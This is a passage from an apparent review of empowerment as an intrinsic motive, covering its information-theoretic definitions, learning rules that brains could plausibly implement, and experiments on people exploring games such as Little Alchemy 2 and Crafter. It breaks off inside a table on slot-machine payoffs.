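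They define effective empowerment for one particular set of skills, from which the agent chooses uniformly, and potential empowerment as the maximum over all sets of skills and all source distributions. To seek potential empowerment, an agent has to estimate that maximum for many states and then plan a route to the best ones. Most skill-learning methods start from a fixed state, estimate the maximum only for that state, and don't plan a route to better ones.

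The difference matters for the behavioural empowerment hypothesis, which concerns potential empowerment. The hypothesis predicts that an animal will go where it has many options, though it may not use them. An animal that chose its actions to be as distinguishable as possible would instead be exercising its control, perhaps by running in a different direction each day.

Other researchers have drawn the same distinction. Leibfried and colleagues noted in 2019 that a policy with high mutual information does not necessarily seek highly empowered states. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) states that standard controllers use one distribution of actions to probe a state and another to decide what to do, and proposes a way to combine them. The terminology is still loose. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* uses "empowerment maximisation" for both raising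 a policy's mutual information and visiting states with high capacity.

Ji and colleagues say that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody has maximised potential empowerment at scale in complex worlds with continuous states. The successful large-scale methods have maximised effective empowerment or something similar. Whether this is right depends on what counts as "at scale". Mohamed and Rezende's agents and Latent-GCE's agents both moved towards states with high estimated capacity, and Latent-GCE's learned from images in one test and controlled a hopping robot in another. But those worlds were simple, and nobody could check the estimates against true values except in small test cases.

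Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, trained agents to seek potential empowerment in grid worlds small enough for exact calculation. As on the 5×5 grid, a long horizon made nearly all states score the same, so they added up the empowerment for every horizon, giving longer horizons less weight. On the 5×5 grid, this sum would still be higher at the centre than in a corner, because the agent can reach five cells in one step from the centre and only three from a corner. They report that agents first trained this way needed less data to learn to reach particular goals. This result supports seeking potential empowerment as preparation for later tasks, but it leaves open whether an approximate value would work as well.

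### Whether control helps with later tasks

Ji and colleagues examined mathematically why empowerment might be useful preparation. They first proved that highly empowered states are central in a particular sense. Each skill leads to a probability distribution over future states. The centre is the distribution that is as close as possible, in KL divergence, to all those the agent could produce. The potential empowerment equals the distance from this centre to the farthest distribution. At the stiff door, these distances are the scores of waiting and pulling, which both equal the capacity once the source distribution is optimal.

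They also relate empowerment to the time an agent saves by committing to a skill. If eight skills lead reliably to eight different rooms, an agent that picks a skill at random each time needs eight attempts on average to reach a given room, while an agent that commits to the right skill needs one. The difference between the base-2 logarithms of these numbers is 3 bits, which is the agent's empowerment.

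This helps explain why doorways have high empowerment. In an 8×8 grid divided by a wall with a gap, empowerment over a short horizon was high both at the gap and in the middle of each half. Over a longer horizon, it was highest at the gap, where different skills quickly lead to different halves. In another grid, a key gave access to more cells, and the agent fetched the key before going to the centre.

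The main positive result concerns an agent that learns its skills before it knows the rewards. The agent is then told the reward in each state and picks the skill with the highest average reward. Ji and colleagues assume that the rewards are independent and follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a variance equal to the number of states. They prove that, for any finite set of states, the agent's average reward is at least about half its mutual information in nats.

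For example, if an agent can reliably choose between two final states, it has 0.69 nats of information, and the theorem guarantees an average reward of at least 0.34, while the true average is 0.80. The guarantee is closest to the true average when an agent has strong control over a few distinct outcomes, and becomes looser as the number of outcomes grows.

A more empowered state can be worse without contradicting the theorem. Ji and colleagues compare a state from which an agent can reliably reach either of two targets with one from which it can aim at any of three, hitting the chosen target 77% of the time and otherwise landing on one of the others. The two-target state has more empowerment (1 bit versus 0.57 bits) but a lower average reward (0.80 versus 0.95).

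This reversal depends on giving the rewards a larger variance when there are three targets than when there are two. If the variance is one in both cases, the two-target state is slightly better, with an average of 0.56 against 0.55. The general point still holds, because if the agent in the three-target state hits its chosen target 80% of the time, that state's average rises to 0.59, although it has only 0.66 bits.

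Continuous states cause a more serious problem. A thousand skills might place a hand at a thousand distinct points within the same millimetre. If the agent could distinguish all the points, it would have about 10 bits of empowerment, but for most purposes one point is as good as another. Ji and colleagues prove that if nearby states have similar rewards, empowerment can be infinite in such a case even when the difference in reward between skills is arbitrarily small. Researchers assume some noise in continuous states, which makes very small differences count for less, but the right amount of noise depends on which differences matter.

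Their last negative result holds even with finitely many states. If rewards vary only in ways that the agent's skills do not affect, no amount of empowerment helps. For example, an agent that controls a thousand lights but cannot reach any food will starve. The positive theorem rules out this case by assuming that every state is equally likely to matter.

Food, mates and safety matter far more to an animal than most other things it could affect. One remedy is to measure control over only some parts of the state. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* does this with a simulated sensor that picks out the parts an agent seeks to control. The simulation's designer chooses that sensor. An animal's equivalent would have to evolve by natural selection, so even a good estimate of control would depend on some inherited knowledge of what is worth controlling.

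## Estimates that neural circuits could carry out

The programs described so far could replay a situation, sample thousands of imagined action sequences, or train large networks on stored experience. An animal can do these things only to a limited extent, but it could still learn simpler quantities, such as how much the outcomes of its possible next actions differ or how well it recognises the effects of its own actions. Some of these quantities measure a limited form of control, while others only seem to.

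### What a brain has to work with

An animal can't repeat a moment to try something else. To try all 3,125 five-step sequences once from every cell of the 5×5 grid, an agent would need 390,625 actions. At one per second, that would take four and a half days nonstop, not counting the walks back to each starting cell. Learning what single steps do and combining them avoids most of these trials, but any errors in the single steps then add up.

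The brain also has little time to compute empowerment. Nerve cells take several milliseconds to respond to one another, so a decision made in half a second allows roughly a hundred operations in a row, although millions of cells can work in parallel on each one. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote needed about 50 rounds of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm for each five-step value, and every round has three stages that must run in order. A brain working this way would need more than half a second for a single value. It would do better to learn the values gradually and only look them up when it has to choose.

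A synapse, the connection between two nerve cells, can change in response to the activity of the cells it joins, and chemicals such as dopamine can broadcast one signal to many synapses at once. Backpropagation, the standard way to train artificial networks, gives each connection its own error signal, computed backwards through all the later layers. Neuroscientists disagree about whether brains do anything equivalent, so a learning rule that needs only local activity and a broadcast signal is the safer assumption.

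Finally, the animal's model of the world is learned and partly wrong. Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018) note in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* that an agent generally cannot access the world's true probabilities, although researchers often simplify the calculations by assuming that it knows some of them.

### Control as the animal believes it to be

A brain could at best estimate its subjective empowerment, the control it believes it has. A person who believes that a disconnected lift button works has one bit of subjective empowerment over the lift but zero bits of objective empowerment. People can also underestimate their control, as when someone has never noticed a button that works.

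Subjective empowerment can also change while the surroundings stay the same. *Active Inference* shows this with a small maze that has cheese in one arm and a shock in the other. The agent can go left, go right, or visit a cue that reveals where the cheese is. Once it enters an arm, it stays there and keeps getting the same result.

Before the agent has seen the cue, left and right each give an even chance of cheese or shock, so it can't use them to bring about different results. It can only choose between gambling and looking at the cue, which gives it one bit of empowerment. After looking, it expects a different result from each of its three actions, so it has log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. If it gambles instead, it ends up in an arm where its actions don't affect the result, so it has zero bits.

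The agent's probabilities are correct throughout, given what it knows. Someone who already knew where the cheese was would calculate 1.58 bits from the start, so the rise comes entirely from the agent's learning. An animal that sought subjective empowerment would therefore have a reason to gather information, but only information that helps it tell its options apart.

*Active Inference* adds a third notion, "true" empowerment, for what the agent can actually do given its mistaken beliefs and its preferences, but acknowledges having no working definition of it. This matters for biology because natural selection would presumably favour true empowerment. An animal gains nothing from believing it can jump a ravine if it can't.

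### How much the next action matters

The simplest estimate looks one action ahead and asks how much the results of the available actions differ. Mimi Liljeholm, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, and her colleagues call this instrumental divergence. Mistry and Liljeholm (2016), in *Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control*, define it as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the actions' outcome probabilities. *Substance use and the value of control* writes out the formula for two actions, given here in bits:

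D = ½ Σₒ P₁(o) log₂ [P₁(o) / P\*(o)] + ½ Σₒ P₂(o) log₂ [P₂(o) / P\*(o)]

P₁(o) and P₂(o) are the probabilities of outcome o after actions 1 and 2, and P\*(o) is their average. D is the mutual information between action and outcome when the agent chooses the two actions equally often. It is therefore one-step empowerment without the search for the best source distribution.

Mistry and Liljeholm used two types of slot machine that paid out coloured tokens. Both types gave the second colour 30% of the time. The other 70% of the time, one type gave the first colour and the other gave the third. A player who can choose between the two types has a divergence of 0.7 bits, because the token identifies the type 70% of the time and gives no information about it otherwise. A player with two machines of the same type has a divergence of zero. Each machine has the same outcome entropy, 0.88 bits, so a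 player can't detect the difference in control from uncertainty alone.

An animal could learn the probabilities with a simple rule. After taking action a, it adjusts its estimate for every outcome o:

P(o|a) ← P(o|a) + η [1(o) − P(o|a)]

1(o) is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others, and η is a small learning rate. The rule is local because each estimate changes only when its own action occurs. Students in the experiment learned four such sets of probabilities in about two practice sessions on average, playing each machine at least ten times per session. Combining the estimates takes only one term for each action-outcome pair.

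Learning from few trials makes this estimate too high. Suppose two buttons both turn on a red or a green light at random. After one press of each, the lights will differ half the time, and the buttons will then seem to give a full bit of control. The average estimate is therefore half a bit, although the true value is zero. After ten presses of each, the average falls to about 0.04 bits. A brain that used this estimate in unfamiliar places would tend to see control where there is none. An untrained decoder tends to make the opposite error, missing control that exists.

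Leaving out the search for the best source distribution lowers the empowerment estimate only slightly when there are two actions, as at the door with the stiff latch. But the estimate can be far too low when many actions are redundant, as it was for the agent with 99 equivalent actions and one different one.

A more serious flaw is that the estimate ignores everything after the next step. A caged bird that can hop to either of two perches has a divergence of one bit. So does a bird at an open window that can stay indoors or fly out, even though the second bird could soon be almost anywhere. Treating whole movements such as "fly to the woods" as single actions makes the estimate cover more time, but then the animal needs enough experience of each movement's results.

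The formula also doesn't depend on who chooses. If a computer alternated between the slot machines for the player, the divergence between them would still be 0.7 bits, but the player would have no control. *Substance use and the value of control* therefore stresses that the divergence reflects controllability only when actions are freely chosen. An animal would have to combine the divergence with some sign that the choice is its own.

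Liljeholm and colleagues reported in 2013 that activity in the inferior parietal lobule, a region towards the back of the brain, varied with instrumental divergence. This is direct neural evidence for the quantity, but only a correlation.

### Recognising one's own effects

Instrumental divergence requires a comparison between actions. An animal can instead get a signal from the one action it took, by checking whether the result identifies it. The variational bound supplies the formula:

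c = log₂ q(a|s, s′) − log₂ p(a|s)

p(a|s) is the probability with which the animal chose action a in state s, and q(a|s, s′) is the decoder's guess. The signal is positive if the result makes the action easier to guess and negative if it points to a different action.

With the 90% switch and equal choice, a perfect decoder gives +0.85 bits each time the switch works and −2.32 bits each time it fails. Over many presses, these signals average the 0.53 bits found earlier. Single signals vary so much that an animal would need about 90 presses before the typical error of its average fell to 0.1 bits.

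A brain could average the signal with a critic, a part of a learning system that stores how much of some quantity to expect from each state. Temporal-difference learning corrects the stored value after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + η [c + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The discount γ, between zero and one, sets how much weight the critic gives to later signals. If γ is zero, V(s) is the average one-step signal in state s. Each experience then requires one decoder reading and one correction, and a decision needs only stored values.

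The decoder can learn locally too, as long as suitable cues are already available. Suppose one cell represents each cue and sends connections to cells that represent the possible actions. After an action, each connection changes by

Δw = η [1(a) − q(a|s, s′)] x

where x is the cue's activity and 1(a) is one for the action that the animal took and zero for the others. The rule needs the cue, the guess and a copy of the motor command. Finding good cues in raw sights and sounds is the harder part, because a network with several layers again has to work out which connections caused an error.

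#### Models of movement

Research on motor control makes it plausible that the brain has both ingredients. A forward model uses a copy of the command sent to the muscles to predict what a movement will feel or look like. People can hardly tickle themselves, and the usual explanation is that a forward model predicts the touch and weakens the response to it. An inverse model works out which command would produce a desired movement. Many researchers think these models are at least partly in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain.

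The decoder that empowerment needs has to do more than an inverse model for movement. To reach for a cup, the brain only has to find one command that works, and if two would work equally well, it can always use the same one. The decoder estimates which command was already sent, so it has to give each of the two its correct probability.

A forward model could supply the signal instead, because Bayes' rule makes c equal to

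log₂ p(s′|s, a) − log₂ p(s′|s)

if all the probabilities are correct. This is how much better the animal predicts the result when it takes its own action into account. It would need two predictions, one with the copy of the command and one without. The evidence for forward models supports the prediction with the copy, but it doesn't show that the brain subtracts the other one or treats the difference as a reward.

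#### Dopamine and the discovery of actions

In 2006 Peter Redgrave and Kevin Gurney proposed that dopamine carries a signal that seems close to this one. Dopamine cells fire a short burst after an unexpected event, such as a flash of light. The standard account treats the burst as a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. Redgrave and Gurney objected that the burst begins within about a tenth of a second, usually before the animal has moved its eyes to look. They argued that the brain could hardly have worked out the event's value by then.

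On their account, the burst helps the animal discover what it did to cause the event. The dopamine reaches the striatum, a deep brain structure that helps select actions, at about the same time as signals about the animal's recent movements and surroundings. The burst strengthens whatever was active just before the event, so the animal tends to repeat what it was doing. Over many repetitions, movements that had nothing to do with the event drop out, leaving the ones that reliably cause it.

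This would be a good way to learn which actions have effects, but the burst doesn't measure control. It fades as the event becomes predictable, whereas c stays at one bit for a perfect switch no matter how often the animal uses it. A random flash can also trigger the burst and strengthen an action that had no effect. Redgrave and Gurney's proposal therefore fits better as a way to train a decoder than as an innate reward for being in control. The timing of the burst and its inputs from fast visual pathways support the proposal, but researchers still dispute whether it or the reward account correctly interprets the burst.

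#### Where the signal misleads

The signal depends on what the animal actually does, so the critic estimates effective empowerment, and only over one step. A state where the animal always takes the same action scores zero, even if many others are available.

Adding up later signals doesn't measure control over a longer horizon. If an animal plays forever with a perfect two-way switch and chooses both positions equally often, a discount factor γ of 0.9 gives a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10 bits. But the switch's empowerment is one bit at every horizon, because it can only ever be in one of two positions. A place from which the animal could reliably reach any of eight rooms has 3 bits of empowerment, yet this sum would score the switch higher.

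Feedback from the animal's own body causes a different error. An animal that feels its legs can tell which way it tried to step even when walls block every direction. If it chooses among five movements equally often, a decoder that receives this feedback estimates 2.32 bits whether or not anything outside the body responds.

A version of this problem appears in the maze example in *Active Inference*. In the standard software version, the agent also observes its position, so each action gives different observations from the start, and empowerment is at its maximum before the agent has learned anything about the cheese. The paper suggests measuring control only over the kinds of observation the agent has preferences about.

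The decoder signal is plausible because each of its parts resembles something brains seem to do. But no evidence described here shows a brain combining these parts into a running estimate of control.

### Comparing predicted futures

Another candidate asks how an animal's next action changes where it will spend its time. A successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, stores how often each state is likely to follow the present one, giving less weight to later visits. In a version that also depends on the first action, the entry for state x is

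M(s, a, x) = (1 − γ) Σₖ γᵏ Pr(Sₖ₊₁ = x | s, a)

with k starting at zero. The factor 1 − γ makes the entries for each action add up to one. They can then serve as probabilities, namely those of finding the animal in each state at a random later moment. If γ is 0.9, that moment is ten steps away on average.

The mutual information between the first action and the state at that later moment is

C(s) = Σₐ p(a|s) Σₓ M(s, a, x) log₂ [M(s, a, x) / M̄(s, x)]

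where M̄(s, x) is the average of M(s, a, x) over the actions, weighted by how often the animal chooses them. Vivek Myers and colleagues published a related combination in 2024, using contrastively trained successor representations to make assistants that increase a person's influence over future states. The simple table and the examples below are the author's own illustration of how a brain might do something similar.

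Temporal differences can fill in the table from one stream of experience. After taking action a in state s, arriving in s′ and choosing a′, the animal corrects every entry in one row:

M(s, a, x) ← M(s, a, x) + η [(1 − γ) 1(x = s′) + γM(s′, a′, x) − M(s, a, x)]

The animal doesn't have to wait to see where it ends up, because the row for its next state and action already holds a prediction. On the 5×5 grid with five actions, the table has 25 × 5 × 25 = 3,125 entries, however far ahead the animal looks, whereas the full table for ten-step sequences has over nine million rows for a single starting cell.

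#### Effects that last

Looking further ahead changes which places score highly. Suppose two buttons light different lamps for one step, and then both lamps stay dark. The next-step divergence is one bit. When γ is 0.9, only a tenth of the discounted future differs between the buttons, so C is 0.1 bits.

The estimate works better at a doorway between two rooms. Suppose an animal steps left or right equally often and then spends 90% of its discounted future in the room it entered. The room alone then gives as much information about the first step as the noisy switch gives about the choice of position, so C is at least 0.53 bits. In the middle of an open floor, the effect of the first step fades as the animal wanders. So the successor table can pick out doorways, whereas a one-step measure would give the open floor a higher value.

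However, C doesn't capture any control that a one-step measure would miss. If the state includes everything relevant to the future, the first action can affect later states only through the next state, so later states can't carry more information about that action than the next state does. C is therefore never higher than the one-step mutual information for the same action probabilities.

Delayed effects are a problem for the same reason. If a lever releases food a minute later, the next state has to include a sign that the lever has moved. If the animal's representation lacks that sign, both actions lead to the same row, and the learning rule computes no difference between them.

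#### Habits and traps

The table predicts the future under the animal's present habits. A rabbit in a field might step north, south, east or west equally often, then always go down its burrow and stay there. Its first step gives two bits of one-step control but affects only a tenth of the discounted future, so C is 0.2 bits. If the rabbit changed its habits, C would rise even though the field and the rabbit's abilities stayed the same.

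Now suppose the rabbit faced two doors that led to separate cages and would lock behind it. The two futures never overlap, so C is one bit. A rabbit that sought high C would prefer this situation to the field, because C fully counts the choice between the doors but doesn't count any choices the rabbit would still have afterwards.

A stored table also adapts slowly. If someone blocks a passage, the entries for distant cells still contain the old routes until the animal has passed through enough of the places in between or replayed the change in its head.

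There is neural evidence for the predictive part. Kimberly Stachenfeld, Matthew Botvinick and Samuel Gershman argued in 2017 that place cells in the hippocampus, which fire when an animal is in particular places, behave like entries in a successor representation. One sign is that on a familiar track, the cells' firing often spreads backwards, towards where the animal comes from. Other models of the hippocampus can explain some of the same results. Even if Stachenfeld and colleagues are right, their evidence is about where an animal expects to go, and doesn't show that the brain estimates control by comparing these expectations for different first actions.

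### Keeping many paths open

In 2024, Jorge Ramírez-Ruiz, Rubén Moreno-Bote and colleagues proposed the maximum occupancy principle, which replaces control with variety as the agent's goal. Under this principle, agents act to fill as much of the space of possible future paths as they can. Food is then useful because it lets an animal keep moving, so it needs no separate reward.

Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization*, gives the value of a state under the principle as

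V(s) = E Σₜ γᵗ [αH(A|sₜ) + βH(S′|sₜ, aₜ)]

The first entropy is the variety of the agent's actions, and the second is the uncertainty of the next state after each action. The weights α and β set how much each counts. In the usual version α is one and β is zero, so only the variety of actions counts. The best achievable values then obey

V\*(s) = ln Σₐ exp[γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a) V\*(s′)]

A program can set every state's value to zero and then apply this formula repeatedly. After one pass, a state where the agent can act is worth the logarithm of its number of actions. Further passes add value from later states. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote report that about 250 passes were enough in their grid world with uncertain food. The agent then chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp[γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a) V\*(s′)], so actions that lead to more variety are more likely, but the others remain possible.

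A brain could learn such values for its current way of acting with the same kind of critic as before:

V(s) ← V(s) + η [−ln p(a|s) + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The reward is now the surprise of the animal's own action, so unlikely actions are rewarded more. This rule needs no decoder and no comparison of outcomes, so it requires the least computation of the estimates considered here.

It can still produce flexible behaviour. In Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's simulation, the agent wandered widely when it had more than half of its maximum energy and headed for food when it had less. It visited both food sources in 94% of its lifetimes and made about 13 trips between them per thousand steps, so it would seem to an onlooker to be keeping its options open.

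#### A hundred dead buttons

Action entropy can be high even when empowerment is zero. In a room with 100 buttons that do nothing, an agent that presses them at random has an action entropy of log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, at every step, but its empowerment is zero. If the room instead has two buttons, one that turns a lamp red and one that turns it green, the agent has one bit of both action entropy and empowerment.

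If γ is 0.99 and the agent stays wherever it goes, the dead panel is worth ln 100/(1 − 0.99), or 461 nats, and the lamp is worth 69. An agent that follows the maximum occupancy principle would almost certainly choose the dead panel.

Kiefer notes that a negative β makes the principle approximate empowerment, because the agent then avoids unpredictable results while still varying its actions. This deals with noise but leaves the dead buttons as attractive as before. The table compares the scores for a single step when the agent chooses its actions equally often:

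| Situation | Action entropy (bits) | Action entropy minus outcome uncertainty (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two buttons, lamp always obeys | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two buttons, lamp obeys 90% of the time | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Two buttons, lamp changes at random | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 100 dead buttons | 6.64 | 6.64 | 0.00 |

The middle column, with α = 1 and β = −1, equals H(A) − H(S′|A), whereas mutual information is H(S′) − H(S′|A). The two agree when the outcomes are as varied as the actions. A dead panel has many actions and only one outcome, so using H(A) in place of H(S′) makes the score 6.64 bits too high. To correct this, the agent would have to learn which actions have the same result, which again requires a decoder or a comparison of outcomes.

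The same problem appears on the plain 5×5 grid. If a step into the wall counts as an action, every cell offers five actions and has a value of ln 5/(1 − 0.99), or 161 nats, so the agent has no reason to prefer the centre to a corner. In Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's version, preferences arise because the agent can run out of energy. A dead agent has only one action, staying where it is, so death has a value of zero and the agent avoids it.

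Kiefer objects to treating death as a state without entropy. A living body keeps itself in order, and its breakdown would increase the entropy of the system as a whole. In his view, the principle leads an agent to protect itself only because the model already separates the agent's actions from the rest of the world. An animal also can't learn the value of death from its own experience, so it would have to infer that value or inherit warning signs such as hunger and pain.

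It is plausible, but not established, that the brain uses path entropy. Recordings from dopamine cells support temporal-difference learning about rewards, but they don't show that the brain treats variety in its own actions as a reward. Animals vary their behaviour, but they could do so out of curiosity or to be less predictable to predators.

### An agent with a cortex-like memory

*Hierarchical intrinsically motivated agent planning behavior with dreaming in grid environments* (Dzhivelikian, Latyshev and colleagues, 2022) estimates an agent's empowerment using a sequence memory based on a simplified model of cells in the cortex. The cells send all-or-nothing signals, and only a few are active at a time. The memory learns without backpropagation, by strengthening connections between cells that are active in succession.

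As the agent moves around, the memory learns which states follow which. To estimate empowerment, it starts from the present state and predicts all the possible next states at once, as one overlapping pattern of activity. It uses that pattern to predict the states two steps ahead, and so on up to four. Along the way, it keeps a rough count of how many routes lead to each state. The program matches the final pattern against stored states, turns the counts into probabilities and calculates their entropy:

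E ≈ −Σₛ p(s) log₂ p(s)

This avoids listing the action sequences, and the overlapping predictions let many cells look ahead efficiently in parallel. But in a world without noise, this entropy equals empowerment only if the agent uses the best source distribution, and Dzhivelikian and colleagues don't search for it. Even their "ideal" value, which uses the true map of the world, is therefore the mutual information for one fixed way of choosing actions and can be lower than empowerment.

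Dzhivelikian and colleagues tested the estimate in a maze of four rooms joined by narrow gaps, after the agent had taken 10,000 random steps. More steps did not improve its predictions. The best version, which took the most common count among the cells representing a state, resembled the ideal map and showed the ring of positions through the rooms and gaps from which the agent could reach the most places. It overestimated empowerment at the gaps, partly because similar-looking states had overlapping patterns, so the memory mixed up their counts and sometimes predicted states that could not come next. The values were compared as maps, which show that the pattern was about right but not how large the errors were on average.

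Corners caused another mismatch. In a corner, two of the four moves run into walls and leave the agent where it is. The memory records which states can follow a given state but not which actions lead to them, so it counts the two blocked moves as one. For a single step, this gives three equally likely results and an estimate of 1.58 bits, compared with 1.5 bits if the agent chooses its four moves equally often. Dzhivelikian and colleagues count the difference as an error, but the memory's estimate equals the true one-step empowerment, log₂ 3.

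Leaving out actions matters much more in a noisy world. Suppose gusts of wind carry an animal to one of four places at random, whatever it does. An estimate based on a memory of which states follow which would give four possible futures and an entropy of two bits, but the animal's empowerment is zero. Dzhivelikian and colleagues restrict their formula to deterministic worlds, where this can't happen. They suggest adding information about actions, which their agent already records in a separate memory and uses to practise in imagination.

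Their test of empowerment as a motive is less encouraging. The agent had to find a resource that moved to a new place each time it ran out. To test the motive under the most favorable conditions, the experimenters supplied the ideal four-step values instead of the memory's estimates. When these values strongly influenced the agent, it kept circling the ring of high-scoring cells, so the experimenters made the influence fade over time.

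With that change, empowerment helped the agent find the resource faster than it did without any added motive, but random numbers and a constant signal of zero helped about as much. Dzhivelikian and colleagues conclude that the benefit probably came from disrupting the agent's old habits whenever it started to do badly. The agent's separate brain-like pathway for intrinsic motivation was enough to do that, whatever signal it carried.

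## What experiments on people and animals show

Most experiments on control measure something simpler than channel capacity over many steps. Some researchers count how many things a player could make next, some compare the results of two actions, and some record only whether an animal can stop a shock. A preference for control is evidence of an innate drive only if the subjects had no other reason to want control, such as money, food or new things to discover.

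### A game of combining elements

In the online game Little Alchemy 2, players start with earth, fire, water and air and combine elements two at a time. Fire and earth make lava, for example, which the player can then use in further combinations. The game has 720 elements, and only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs, or 1.3%, produce anything. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed 4.7 million attempts by 29,493 players, who received no outside reward.

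Here, an element's empowerment is the number of different elements it can help to make. "Human" scores 83 and "alien" scores one. A pair of elements gets the score of the element it produces, so combining life with clay, which makes a human, is more empowering than combining life with space, which makes an alien.

Players don't know the game's rules in advance, so Brändle and colleagues used neural networks to approximate their expectations. The networks received numerical descriptions of each word's meaning, derived from Wikipedia text, and learned from part of the game's list of combinations. For pairs outside that part, one network predicted whether the pair would work and another predicted what it would make. The score was

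value of a pair = P(success) × Σₑ P(result is e) × (number of elements that e should help to make)

This is a learned count of future possibilities, not a channel capacity. The game has no noise, so a player's exact empowerment over the next combination is log₂(K + 1), where K is the number of new elements the player could make and the 1 stands for a failed attempt. An element that raises K from 20 to 30 adds 0.56 bits, while one that raises it from 100 to 110 adds only 0.14, but the count treats these gains alike. The count also includes combinations with elements the player doesn't have yet, so "human" scores 83 even for a player who could use it in only ten ways.

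To test the score, Brändle and colleagues compared each pair a player chose with a random pair that the same player could have tried. They also tested whether players instead favoured elements they had rarely used, elements they had just used, or pairs that seemed likely to work.

Empowerment predicted the choices with a coefficient of 0.38, and a preference for rarely used elements also predicted them, with a coefficient of 0.22. Recent use had a much larger coefficient, 1.76, partly because the game leaves elements on the screen after a failed attempt. Accounting for recent use left the effect of empowerment almost unchanged.

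Expected success is harder to separate from empowerment, because a pair that makes nothing has no empowerment either. Brändle and colleagues therefore compared pairs that both worked or both failed, and calculated empowerment from the game's true rules. The coefficient for empowerment was 0.08, which means that each extra unit of score raises the odds of choosing a pair by 8%, compared with 46% for the original coefficient of 0.38. The two analyses may use different units, but the drop suggests that much of the original effect came from players avoiding pairs that looked likely to fail.

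Players were also more likely to keep playing after they had found elements with many uses. Recent success in itself made them less likely to keep playing. Brändle and colleagues suggest that players like to stop soon after a discovery.

Players could produce all of these results without valuing control. An element with many uses leads to many discoveries, so a player who enjoyed making new elements and thought one combination ahead would also prefer a human to an alien.

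In a further experiment, Brändle and colleagues paid people ten cents for each new element. One group of 97 played with ordinary names and pictures, and another group of 98 played by the same rules with nonsense names and scrambled pictures. Empowerment predicted choices in the first version (coefficient 0.30) but not in the second (−0.05). Players therefore seem to have used their knowledge of the world to judge an element's uses. The payment also gave them a financial reason to prefer useful elements.

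The findings are consistent with players quickly estimating how useful an element will be over a horizon of two combinations, one to make the element and one to use it. They are evidence against the idea that players only look for options they have rarely tried. Path entropy could also explain the findings. Every new element adds the same number of pairs to try next, so the variety of the next action can't explain a preference for "human". But "human" leads to a larger collection later, so an agent that valued variety over a long future would prefer it too.

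### Exploring an open world

In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) calculated an actual channel capacity, though only over one step. They observed 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 playing Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft but simpler, in which players collect materials, make tools, find food and fight monsters. Participants had up to 20 minutes, with no stated goal and no visible score. Adults took over 2,700 actions on average, and children over 1,300.

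The researchers recorded which of the game's achievements each player reached, such as making a wooden pickaxe. They calculated three quantities from each player's record. Entropy measured the variety of situations the player had been in. Information gain increased each time the player tried an action in a situation, but by less with each repetition. For empowerment, they estimated how often each action had led to each next situation, ran the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm for every situation, and added up the results. They left out movements from place to place.

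In adults, entropy, empowerment and information gain all rose with the scores based on achievements. In children, only entropy and empowerment did. The article reports these relationships as statistically significant but doesn't state their strength. With groups of this size, a linear correlation must be at least about 0.4 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

Empowerment and achievements are related partly because of how empowerment is measured. An achievement is a change the player caused, such as turning wood into a tool, and the empowerment calculation uses the same changes. A player who makes more tools also gets into more situations, each of which can add to the player's total empowerment. The total therefore reflects what the player has done and learned, whereas empowerment is usually defined as the control available in one situation.

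The treatment of untried actions may strengthen this effect. Lidayan and colleagues assume that an untried action is equally likely to lead to any situation, and they describe this as low empowerment. That is correct if the player has tried nothing in a situation, because all the actions then look the same. But once the player has tried one action, its known result differs from the equal probabilities assumed for the others. With 100 possible situations, this difference gives a capacity of 0.96 bits even if the action did nothing. Unless the program handles such cases separately, players can raise their score just by trying one action in many situations.

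The artificial agents in the study are a stronger reason not to infer a motive from a high score. Lidayan and colleagues trained 13 agents for a million steps each to seek unfamiliar situations. These agents reached higher empowerment than the children and explored about as well, except that they covered less of the map. Their training did not reward empowerment, so seeking novelty can evidently produce it as a by-product.

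Adults scored higher than every kind of trained agent on all three quantities. Lidayan and colleagues conclude that empowerment appeared to drive human performance alongside the other two. But the adults already knew a lot about tools, food and danger, while the agents started from scratch. The researchers didn't train an agent to seek empowerment, because the computation was too demanding, so the study doesn't directly compare empowerment with novelty as a motive.

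Goals may also explain some of the exploration. Among ten children who talked to themselves enough to analyse, those who mentioned goals more often reached more achievements, with a correlation of 0.80. The sample is tiny, and successful exploration might have prompted the talk about goals.

The Crafter results are consistent with a one-step estimate of control, but also with curiosity or the pursuit of goals. To distinguish these explanations, an experiment would need to vary how much control people have while holding constant whatever else might attract them.

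### Control with payoffs held equal

Mistry and Liljeholm came close to this with the slot machines described in the previous section. In each of 36 rounds, a student chose one of two rooms and then played six times on the machines there. Each room had two machines, of different types in a high-divergence room and of the same type in a zero-divergence room. When the two rooms had the same average payoff, the 24 students chose the high-divergence room more often than chance, by about one standard deviation.

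High-divergence rooms also offered a greater variety of colours, so a second experiment with 24 students separated control from variety. The student would play in one of the two rooms, and a computer would alternate between the machines in the other. Students chose the high-divergence room more often when they would play in it themselves. When the computer would play there, they chose it at about chance level, although it still offered more colours.

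This rules out a simple liking for varied outcomes and counts against path entropy, at least as the only motive. Every room in the first experiment had two machines, and every machine had the same outcome entropy, so an agent that valued varied actions or uncertain outcomes would have had no preference between the rooms.

Money is harder to rule out as an explanation. The value of the tokens changed every few rounds, always after the student had committed to a room, and a student in a high-divergence room could respond by switching to the better machine. The table shows the average payoff per play. Every machine gave red 30% of the time. The rest of the time, "green machines" gave green and "blue machines" gave blue.

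| Value of blue, green and red tokens | Room with two green machines | Room with two blue machines | Room with one of each, played equally | Room with one of each, always using the better machine |
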